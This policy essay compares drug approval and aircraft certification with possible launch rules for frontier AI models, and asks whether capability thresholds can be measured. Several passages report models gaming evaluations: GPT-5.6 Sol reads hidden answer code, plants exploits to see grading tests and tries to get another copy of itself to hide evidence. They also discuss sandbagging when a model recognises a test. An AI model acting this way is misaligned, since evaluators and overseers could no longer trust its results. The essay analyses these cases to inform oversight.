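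The FDA was slow to publish its refusal letters. Herder (2018), in *Reviving the FDA's Authority to Publicly Explain*, pointed out that the agency's plans for more openness still covered only drugs it had approved. The FDA published a first batch of the letters in July 2025. In September it said it would release new letters in real time, and posted 89 older ones, according to references in the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills.

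AI has nothing similar. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on its own. If an agency had refused the model and published its letter, outsiders would at least know what OpenAI had to fix, and could ask whether it had done so when a similar model appeared. The agency would have to remove details that could help an attacker, and it should do this itself, because Lurie's results suggest that a company would remove more than necessary.

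### What delay costs

The thalidomide case understates the harm that delaying a drug for approval usually does. Keeping a new sleeping pill off the market for 18 months did patients very little harm, because they could take other sedatives. Delaying a drug that treats a fatal disease leads to deaths, and nobody can identify most of the people the drug would have saved.

Suppose a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. If the FDA takes the full 60 days to accept the application and 180 more to review it, about 660 people die waiting. The review still saves lives on balance if it has more than about a 7% chance of stopping a drug that would have killed 10,000 people. If the drug could kill at most a few hundred people before doctors noticed, the delay would always lose more lives than the review could save. The case for a long review depends on how bad the worst outcome could be and how quickly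 people would notice it.

The FDA later approved 25 (41%) of the 61 drugs whose refusal letters Lurie's team studied, according to a table in Pink Sheet (2015), so for those drugs the refusal was only a delay. The companies may have fixed real problems in the meantime, so the later approvals don't show that the refusals were mistakes, but patients did have to wait. The FDA had also sent 35 of the 61 applications to outside advisers, and it refused 18 that the advisers favoured approving. It was either catching problems the advisers had missed or being more cautious than they thought necessary, and the totals don't show which.

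The 1962 law also made drugs more expensive to develop. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, describes the new trial requirements as rigorous but costly, and traces the idea of "orphaned" drugs to this period. A company can recover the cost of large trials from a drug that millions of people take, but perhaps not from one for a few thousand patients. Some useful drugs may never reach the FDA, so they don't appear among its refusals. An approval rule for AI could discourage specialised models in the same way if each needed its own full review.

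A regulator also needs enough staff. In 1960 the FDA had about a dozen medical officers to review new drugs, and several worked half-time. The thalidomide application filled four volumes, each about as thick as a city phone book, and Kelsey recalled later applications filling 150 or 200. A shortage of reviewers lets bad products through if applications are approved by default. If the regulator must explicitly approve each product, the shortage instead keeps good ones off the market, which gives companies a reason to lobby for a bigger agency or a weaker law.

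Deadlines can also lead a reviewer who is short of time to approve a drug just to finish the review. The FDA can instead meet its deadline by sending the company a complete response letter listing what is missing. An AI agency would need the same option, because a law that gave it 30 days and let it only approve or reject a model would probably lead to some rushed approvals.

### What carries over to AI models

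Most of the procedure doesn't depend on chemistry. A legislature could keep an AI model off the market until an agency approves it, and count missing or spoiled tests against the developer. It could require developers to agree on tests in advance, list every run and open their records, and require the agency to publish its refusals. It could also copy the easier rule for trials and let a developer give a model to a small, supervised group after 30 days without an objection. Merrell's handouts to doctors show why the law would have to set a limit on the group's size and specify who supervises it.

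The drug timetable wouldn't work for AI. After a 240-day wait, a frontier model would often be out of date, and its developer might have trained a successor. Reviews would have to finish within weeks, so the agency would have to start testing before the developer filed, perhaps while the model was still in training.

The FDA also has a narrower task than an AI agency would. It decides whether a drug is safe for the uses on its label, so a reviewer can evaluate a sleeping pill as a treatment for insomnia. A frontier model has no comparable list of uses. The same model may help a student with homework and help someone else attack a hospital's network, and a label won't stop the second person. An AI agency would therefore have to judge the safeguards as well as the model, and check that they keep working against people trying to get around them.

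Drug trials measure harm by exposing people to it. This works when the harm falls on individual patients and is common enough to show up in the trial. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no cases. For many drugs this is good enough, since doctors can report rare cases later and the FDA can withdraw the drug. But nobody can run a trial to measure how often a model helps start an epidemic, and even one case would be too many. The evidence has to come from substitutes, such as Larch's simulated networks, and from arguments about what the substitutes show.

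A drug company gets no value from a drug it can't sell, but an AI developer can use a model to write software or train the next model even if it isn't allowed to sell that model. A ban on sales is therefore a weaker threat to an AI company than to a drug company, and it doesn't address dangers that arise inside the AI company. Aircraft are more like drugs, because a manufacturer has little use for an airliner it can't deliver. But aircraft regulators also have to rule out failures too rare to appear in testing.

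## How aircraft certification holds back a launch, and how it failed on the 737 MAX

An American airline can't carry passengers on a new model of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has approved the design and certified the individual aircraft. Boeing had already built about 30 of its 737 MAX 7 jets and nine of the larger MAX 10 when the FAA approved the MAX 7 in August 2026, according to The Points Guy's *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 after years of delays*. Boeing couldn't deliver any of them before that approval. But the same system had approved the 737 MAX 8, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*.

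### From application to delivery

A manufacturer starts by applying for a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design. Under eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*, the design must generally meet the safety requirements in force on the day of the application. For large airliners, most of these are in Part 25 of the federal aviation regulations. If the existing rules don't cover an unusual feature well, the FAA writes special conditions for it. Together, these requirements form the certification basis.

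Fixing the list early means the manufacturer can't look for easier requirements after seeing its test results. But an application for a large airliner expires after five years. The manufacturer then has to reapply or seek an extension, and it may have to meet newer rules. Boeing applied for the MAX 8 on 30 June 2012 and got its certificate on 8 March 2017, less than four months before the application would have expired. Delay therefore hurts the manufacturer, whereas it helped the company under American drug law before 1962.

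The manufacturer must show that the design meets every requirement, explain to the FAA how it showed this, and certify compliance. It runs its own tests first and must let the FAA run any others the agency needs. Between the company's inspections and the FAA's test, nobody may change the aircraft without the FAA's permission. A similar rule for AI would stop a developer from testing one checkpoint and submitting another.

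Flight tests must stop if the company finds a problem that would make further results meaningless or further flying too dangerous, or if its own test pilot is unable or unwilling to make a required flight. Testing can't resume until the company shows that it has taken corrective action.

Before issuing the type certificate, the FAA must find that the design meets the requirements, or that something else compensates for any it misses. It must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe, so it can refuse an aircraft even if it satisfies every written rule. An application isn't approved automatically if the FAA fails to answer.

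The FAA must also approve the factory's quality system before issuing a production certificate. Each aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. A manufacturer with a production certificate can get airworthiness certificates without further proof, although the FAA may inspect any aircraft first. A bad finding can therefore stop deliveries of an entire design, of everything from one factory, or of a single aircraft.

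### Stopping aircraft that already fly

After delivery, the manufacturer must report certain failures to the FAA within 24 hours of confirming them. If the FAA decides that a design is unsafe, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect aircraft, repair them or change how pilots fly them. In an emergency it can ground every aircraft of that type.

The FAA is often more lenient with aircraft already in service than with new ones. While testing the MAX 7, Boeing discovered that the system that keeps ice off the engines could overheat the front of the engine's casing in dry air, and pieces might break off (Boeing, 2026). The MAX 8 and MAX 9 had the same system, so in 2023 the FAA ordered their pilots to limit its use in dry air to five minutes, and the aircraft kept flying. Boeing asked for a temporary exemption so that it could deliver the MAX 7 as well, but withdrew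 the request in January 2024 under pressure from Congress. The FAA then required a redesigned system before it approved the MAX 7.

The difference is defensible, because grounding more than a thousand aircraft would have been very disruptive and the pilots had a workaround. An AI agency would probably make the same choice about a model that millions of people already used, which makes the decision before launch especially important.

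### One failure in a billion flight hours

Part 25 requires that any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely be "extremely improbable". The FAA interprets this as a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour.

The limit of one in a billion per flight hour comes from the accident record. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, so each could occur at most once per billion hours.

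Nobody can prove by flying the aircraft that a failure has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in any hour. If the chance is *p* per hour, the chance of flying *N* hours without the failure is (1 − *p*)^*N*, or approximately e^(−*pN*). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *p*, testers need to fly without a failure until that chance falls to 5%, which takes ln(20)/*p* hours, or about 3/*p*. For a rate of one in a billion, that is 3 billion hours, which would take a thousand aircraft a thousand years if each flew 3,000 hours a year.

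Boeing reports more than 1,000 hours of flight and ground testing for the MAX 7. Even if these were all flight hours, 1,000 hours without a particular failure would show only that the failure happens less often than about once every 330 hours.

Certification therefore depends on an argument about how the aircraft works. Engineers list the ways each system could fail, classify them by how bad the result would be, and calculate how likely parts are to fail in the combinations that cause the worst results.

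Suppose an airliner has two sensors, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours, and only the failure of both would be catastrophic. If the failures are independent, the chance of both sensors failing in the same hour is one in 10 billion, ten times better than the standard of one in a billion. But if 1% of failures come from something that disables both sensors, such as ice or a maintenance mistake, the chance rises to about one in 10 million, which is a hundred times too high. It is hard to show that the sensors fail independently, even though the calculation itself is easy.

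Software is harder to assess because it doesn't wear out. A design mistake causes the same wrong action whenever the same circumstances arise, so engineers can't look up a failure rate. They rely instead on development assurance, which means controlling how they write requirements, turn them into a design and check the result. The worse a failure could be, the stricter the process has to be.

AI developers can't easily copy this method. They don't write a model's weights line by line, so an inspector can't trace a dangerous behaviour back to a particular requirement. Two safeguards may also fail together, since an attacker will look for a prompt that gets past both. A developer can still make a safety case, a structured argument that its model is safe, but for now it would have no good basis for claiming a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe.

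### Boeing employees who act for the FAA

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and American law lets it delegate some of the work to qualified people outside the agency. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, Boeing runs a unit of its own employees who decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design comply.

Most aviation authorities delegate certification work in some way, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up this review after the crashes, with members from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its members thought that delegating a lot of work does not in itself make aircraft less safe, provided the regulator stays involved and supervises it properly.

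The safety record somewhat supports this view. In the five years before the review, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. This shows that flying can be very safe with a lot of delegation, but not that delegation made it safer, because good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed.

The employees who make these findings depend on Boeing for their pay and promotions, which is an obvious risk. A less obvious risk is that the FAA may not understand the design well enough to decide which findings it should make itself.

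### How MCAS got through certification

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient version of Airbus's A320. The original 737 dated from 1967, and updating it was quicker than designing a new aircraft. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, the new parts and anything they affected generally had to meet current requirements, but older ones could still apply to the rest of the aircraft.

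Keeping the new aircraft similar to the old one also meant that 737 pilots would need little extra training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training. Boeing therefore had a financial reason to play down anything that made the MAX fly differently.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push its nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds and raised the limit on each stabiliser movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The new version could activate on a reading from a single sensor.

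Boeing's safety assessment didn't classify a false activation as catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly notice and correct it. The one-in-a-billion standard therefore didn't apply to the failure that later brought down two aircraft. The assumption came partly from FAA guidance that pilots would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls. But in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA, according to the House Transportation Committee's final report of September 2020.

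The FAA also had trouble keeping track of how MCAS changed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing hadn't consistently updated its safety documents to reflect the changes, and that none of the documents it submitted assessed MCAS as a complete system. The FAA agreed to Boeing's request to leave MCAS out of the draft manual for pilots. As a result, the FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed was not fully aware of the software.

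In a settlement with the Justice Department in January 2021, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him. Even without the deception, the FAA might have missed the problem, because it had too few specialists on the project and some of its engineers had limited experience with important parts of the design. The review concluded that the FAA's "inadequate awareness" of MCAS, along with its limited involvement, left it unable to judge Boeing's work independently.

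Schedule pressure made it harder for Boeing staff to assess the aircraft honestly. The House committee found that Boeing had put a countdown clock in a conference room to remind staff of the programme's deadlines. It also published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA reported feeling undue pressure. The international reviewers heard of similar pressure on engineers working on the MAX.

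The House committee blamed concealment at Boeing and poor supervision by the FAA. The international review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, but that the rule didn't require them to examine how all the changes worked together. The review's chairman, Christopher Hart, warned that complying with every regulation doesn't necessarily make a complex aircraft safe. Both explanations are probably right, because better rules would have led more people to ask about MCAS, but those people would still have needed truthful answers.

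Giving the decisions back to government staff would not have been enough either. The House committee reported that FAA engineers wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables, which debris from a broken engine might cut, but FAA managers overruled them and accepted Boeing's position.

### Two crashes and a late grounding

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta. A faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency directive that added instructions to the flight manual, but the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

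In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA would surely not have approved a new aircraft with an estimate like that. But the MAX was already in service, so the FAA had to weigh the estimate against the cost of grounding the fleet, and it expected Boeing to fix the software before another crash.

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed after another false sensor reading. China, the European Union and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March. The FAA kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months.

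Exactly a year after the Lion Air crash, Hart told the Senate Commerce Committee (2019) about the review's recommendations. Several were meant to make it easier for people to talk to each other, for example by letting Boeing's delegated engineers speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment or of breaking procedure.

### What changed afterwards

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act for it, and let it fine companies whose managers interfered with those employees' findings. Manufacturers had to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including software that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA had to check a company's assumptions about how pilots would respond before it could delegate findings about a new critical feature.

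Congress also barred the FAA from certifying a new airliner after 27 December 2022 unless its cockpit had a modern alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first. The MAX 7 and MAX 10 didn't have one, and neither was ready in time. Boeing's chief executive said the company might have to cancel the MAX 10, and in December 2022 Congress exempted both aircraft.

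In return for exempting Boeing from the safety rule, Congress required it to add a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning and another source of data on the angle between the wings and the airflow, the measurement that had misled MCAS. These changes apply to older MAX aircraft too. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) gives deadlines of October 2027 and October 2029, one and three years after the MAX 10's approval. Boeing couldn't have changed the original deadline by itself, because that took a public vote in Congress.

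On 5 January 2024, a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. This time the design was sound, but the aircraft didn't match it. The FAA grounded similar aircraft for inspection and then limited Boeing to 38 new MAX jets a month, raising the limit to 42 in October 2025. The cap directly affected Boeing's revenue and lasted much longer than the grounding, so the company had a strong reason to improve its factories.

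The FAA approved the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, after requiring changes to its flight-control software, crew alerts and anti-ice system. It approved the MAX 10 on 20 October. Boeing had 1,555 undelivered orders for the MAX 10, more than 30% of its MAX backlog, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026). Ryan reports that the MAX 10 was the first aircraft certified under the full 2020 law. The FAA approved it despite a known software fault, which it judged not to be a safety concern.

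The larger 777X has still not been certified. In September Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, announced another delay because the aircraft's GE9X engines had not yet been certified, according to the German report *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*. El Cronista's *Record-setter* puts the 777X about seven years behind schedule, with certification due in late 2026 or early 2027. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported in November that the date was about to be pushed back again.

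These delays show that the FAA can hold back aircraft that Boeing badly wants to sell, but not yet that the agency's findings are better than before. A hundred MAX 10s, each making 1,500 flights a year, would take about 17 years to reach 2.5 million flights, the number in which an average airliner fleet had one fatal crash. Boeing has recently regained the authority to certify individual aircraft as safe, according to Jalopnik's *FAA Finally Certifies Boeing 737 Max 10 For Commercial Delivery*.

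### Who finds compliance and who can overrule them

An AI agency would probably have to delegate too. Larch's engineers know which of their break-in tests failed for lack of computing power, which an official reading a summary might not know. The agency could authorise one of those engineers to decide on its behalf whether a test was valid. If the engineer decided it wasn't, Larch's chief executive could appeal to the agency but couldn't launch the model in the meantime.

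At OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, company leaders can overrule the staff who advise them on safety. Giving an engineer legal authority would change that, but only if the engineer could talk to the agency directly and the agency could punish managers for retaliating. Requiring the agency's approval to remove the engineer from the role would also help. Boeing's engineers had formal authority when they worked on the MAX, but some still felt pressured.

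The agency would need to make the most important judgements itself. On the MAX, the crucial one was whether a false activation of MCAS would be catastrophic, because that determined how much evidence Boeing needed. An AI developer could similarly avoid a strict test by classifying a capability as minor or assuming that users would notice a mistake. Officials should check these classifications early, and again whenever the developer changes the model.

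They would also have to decide when a new version needs a full review. Aviation rules treat a change as minor only if it has no appreciable effect on safety-related characteristics, which would be a reasonable starting point for AI. But if Larch compared each version only with the one before, ten small updates could add up to a very different model that nobody had tested as a whole. The agency could avoid this by comparing each new version with the last one it had fully reviewed.

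All of this requires officials who know enough to challenge the developer's experts. An agency might struggle to hire enough of these officials because AI companies pay very well. If it can't, delegating will leave the real decisions with the developer, and refusing to delegate will create a long queue.

Managers inside the agency could also give in to a developer, as FAA managers did over the rudder cables. The agency could require any manager who overrules a technical finding to sign an explanation, with a copy sent to an inspector outside the chain of command. A named official would then be responsible for the decision before the launch, though the rule wouldn't stop a bad decision.

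## Can a threshold be written so that crossing it is a matter of fact?

Before a regulator can block a launch, it has to establish that the model crossed the threshold, and outsiders checking a company's promise must be able to do the same. Under Larch's promise, staff count break-ins, and ten out of twenty is too many. That count is only a proxy for what Larch promised to prevent, so an outsider could agree with the count and still disagree about what the model can do.

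### Descriptions, scores and estimates of risk

Most companies describe a capability in words, but Google's description of a dangerous cyber capability includes a number. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that it covers significant help with high-impact attacks that could cut an attacker's costs by a factor of ten or more. Someone still has to estimate what the attack would have cost without the model. Suppose an attack costs $40,000 with the model's help. If the attacker would otherwise have hired specialists for $500,000, the saving is more than tenfold. If free tools would have brought the cost down to $200,000, the saving is fivefold. Two analysts could therefore accept every test result and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

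A test score leaves less to argue about, since anyone with the logs can count break-ins. But the count is only an estimate of what the model can do. If Larch's model could break into exactly half of all networks of this kind, it would score eight or fewer on a random set of twenty about a quarter of the time.

A company could instead set a maximum level of risk, as aviation regulators do with their limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This kind of threshold is closest to what the public cares about, but for AI it is the hardest to check. An analyst might estimate deaths from misuse by multiplying the number of people who would attempt an attack, the increase in their chance of success, and the deaths from a successful attack. If two analysts differ by a factor of ten on each number, their estimates can differ by a factor of 1,000. A risk limit is therefore more useful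 for deciding where to set a capability threshold than for deciding whether a model has crossed it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and an imaginary 24-hour threshold

METR's time horizon looks like a good candidate for a measured threshold. It is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the tests that would grade its work.

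The result depended on how METR scored the cheating. Suppose a law barred the release of any model with a time horizon above 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Best estimate | 95% confidence interval | Best estimate above 24 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | — | Yes |

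Each method has some merit. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, but it might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model for finding a loophole rather than writing the software. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, though it sounds neutral.

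METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure. If the law had adopted that rule in advance, the best estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol would have been under the limit. The law would also have to specify how to treat uncertainty. Under either of the first two methods in the table, GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed the threshold if any part of the interval had to be above 24 hours, but not if the whole interval did.

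Part of the problem is a shortage of hard tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR can estimate a model's limit only if it has enough tasks that the model can't do. The same problem had already affected the estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, which was 12 hours with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Harder tasks would help, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

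METR didn't consider any of its three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. It looked at other benchmark scores from OpenAI and at the long-term trend, and concluded that the model wasn't far beyond the state of the art and didn't reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This was probably sensible, but METR reached its conclusion by expert judgement, which a numerical threshold is supposed to make unnecessary.

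### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which the company's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 Anthropic said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff.

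METR estimated that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

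Several choices could move the result across the threshold. Anthropic had earlier reported a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that part of the rise was a one-off jump from the larger training run behind Mythos, and that the figure falls to about 1.4 after allowing for it. METR warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Staff who used the company's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence.

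It also matters whether the threshold counts all progress or only progress caused by AI. METR estimates that about 80% of the speed-up comes from AI, though it is very unsure of that figure. If Anthropic is moving 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has made it about 1.7 times as fast. Total progress could therefore pass the threshold while the part due to AI remained below it.

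Despite all this, Anthropic and an outside expert reached the same conclusion. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold. Anthropic later said in a stock market filing that it had, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models. The agreement is encouraging, but Anthropic controlled the data, and the public can't repeat the analysis. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that the many redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

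### How many failures rule out a capability

A developer often wants to show that a model can't do something. Suppose Larch's model fails at a dangerous task in all 50 attempts. This result only puts an upper limit on the model's true success rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, the limit is 5.8%, because a model with that success rate would fail all 50 attempts about 5% of the time ((1 − 0.058)^50 ≈ 0.05).

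A success rate of 5.8% per attempt can be dangerous if an attacker can keep trying, because it gives about an even chance of at least one success in 12 attempts and a 95% chance in 50. An attacker might make 50 attempts on computer networks in an afternoon, but might need weeks for each attempt to grow a virus. The success rate that testers need to rule out therefore depends on how easily an attacker can try again.

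Larch would need 299 attempts without a success to rule out a success rate of 1%. These figures assume that the attempts are independent. If Larch ran ten tasks five times each, and the model always got the same result on a given task, the 50 attempts would provide only ten useful observations. Ten failures are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%.

#### Abilities that testers fail to bring out

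The calculation applies to the model as Larch tested it, with particular instructions, tools and computing power. An attacker may use better ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Larch's test setup fails to reveal a dangerous ability that the model has. The model then has at least a 10% chance of passing, however many times Larch runs the test.

Trying different methods is the only way to reduce that chance. Larch could increase the computing allowance, provide better tools, use a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or train a copy on similar tasks. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, another version it called "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up the company's coding software. This was much better than testing the public product.

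Testers can always try one more method, so a threshold has to specify how much effort is enough. Anthropic's 2023 limit, 1% of the original training cost, was arbitrary, but a tester could tell whether the company had respected it, which isn't possible with a promise to make a "serious effort".

#### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. If a model like that deliberately fails dangerous tasks, repeating the tests will only produce more failures.

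Testers can look for signs of this in the model's reasoning. METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. But it warned that a future model with fewer visible problems could be more worrying, because it might have learned to hide them. OpenAI had already told METR about Sol's attempts to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks that ordinary testing before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring, because finding out takes deep access to the developer's internal systems.

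Larch could at least check whether its testers would notice a model that was hiding an ability. It could train one copy to have a harmless stand-in for the dangerous ability and to hide it during tests, then give the testers several copies without saying which one it had altered. If they couldn't find the altered copy, their failure to find the dangerous ability in the real model would mean little. If they did find it, that would be more reassuring, but the real model might hide its abilities in a way that the altered copy didn't.

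### When a developer "cannot rule out" a capability

Since testers can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, some developers take precautions before they are sure it has it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says the company is "treating" all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. OpenAI took the same approach with Astra in August, saying it could not rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. Google has a separate early-warning threshold, which Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview crossed in 2025 on cyberattack tests, according to Newman and colleagues.

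Under a precautionary trigger, uncertainty no longer favours a launch. But "cannot rule out" can't be taken literally, because no amount of testing rules out every possibility. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. Obsolete reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested Opus 4 might help someone make a virus like COVID or a more dangerous flu. But Anthropic said it had ruled out that the model needed the stricter ASL-4 protections. Both judgements may have been right, but to check them, an outsider would have to know how much evidence Anthropic required for each.

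Anthropic made a similar distinction in June 2026. It judged that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers but did not cross the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both judgements can be true if the model helps people who already have expertise and equipment but doesn't provide the help with new weapons that the threshold describes. A reader who cares mainly about the number of deaths may find this distinction odd, because known weapons can kill people too. The distinction also leaves outsiders to argue about when a modified pathogen counts as novel.

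Larch could turn its precautionary trigger into a number. Suppose it will launch only if its test rules out, with 95% confidence, that the model can break into half of all networks of this kind. A model with a true rate of 50% has about a 6% chance of breaking into six or fewer networks out of twenty, and about a 2% chance of breaking into five or fewer, so the model must score no more than five. If Larch counts spoiled runs as break-ins, the model's eight successes and five spoiled runs make thirteen, and Larch can't launch on 1 March.

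This rule also gives Larch a reason to test more thoroughly, because a safe model is more likely to pass a larger test, provided the extra networks really are different from one another. With twenty networks, a model can break into at most five and still pass. With 100, the limit is 41, which raises it from 25% to 41% of the total. A model that would break into only a third of networks would usually fail the small test and usually pass the large one.

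### Perplexity as a shared limit

The shared limit that Altman and Brockman want depends mainly on perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for using perplexity alongside other measurements. Developers would agree not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. For example, they might first need a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's step-by-step reasoning.

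Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which is also called the loss, and a lower score is again better. For each token (a word or piece of a word), they take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to it, then average the results:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to Pachocki, a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave to the correct next token rose from 37% at 0.99 to 47% at 0.76. Pachocki expects more major new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, where that probability would be about 50%.

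#### Why the number is hard to dispute

Two laboratories should get almost exactly the same result if they agree on the checkpoint, the text and how to split it into tokens. They don't need to write clever prompts or decide whether the model cheated. Microsoft has already shown that companies can compare their models this way. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, it reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test data, using the same tokens.

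Most developers have neither OpenAI's test data nor its way of splitting text. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80 per token, while another splits it into 200 longer tokens and has an average loss of 1.00. Both have a total loss of 200, so they predict the file equally well, even though the second looks worse on average loss. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests dividing the total loss by the number of bytes, which would correct for differences in how models split text. Developers would still need shared test data that none of them had trained on.

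A limit based on perplexity could also work better than one based on computation, such as 10²⁶ operations, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of computation. Perplexity falls when those improvements make a model better at predicting text.

Developers now want a low score, but a limit would give those near it a reason to want a higher one. They could submit an earlier checkpoint, or train a copy to predict the test text badly. An outside tester would therefore have to confirm which checkpoint the developer was using and keep the test data secret until the measurement.

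#### What it misses

Perplexity mainly measures the results of pretraining. Zvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, according to Lee's figures, the length of software task that METR estimated OpenAI's models could do rose about 90-fold, from about 4 minutes to about 6 hours. A perplexity limit alone would have missed most of that increase.

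Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Nobody can say that a model at 0.70 can make a weapon while one at 0.71 can't, and he says he doesn't know what abilities will appear in the range he expects to matter. The lowest possible score is also unknown. As models approach it, smaller improvements in perplexity will bring larger gains in ability, so steps of the same size will become riskier.

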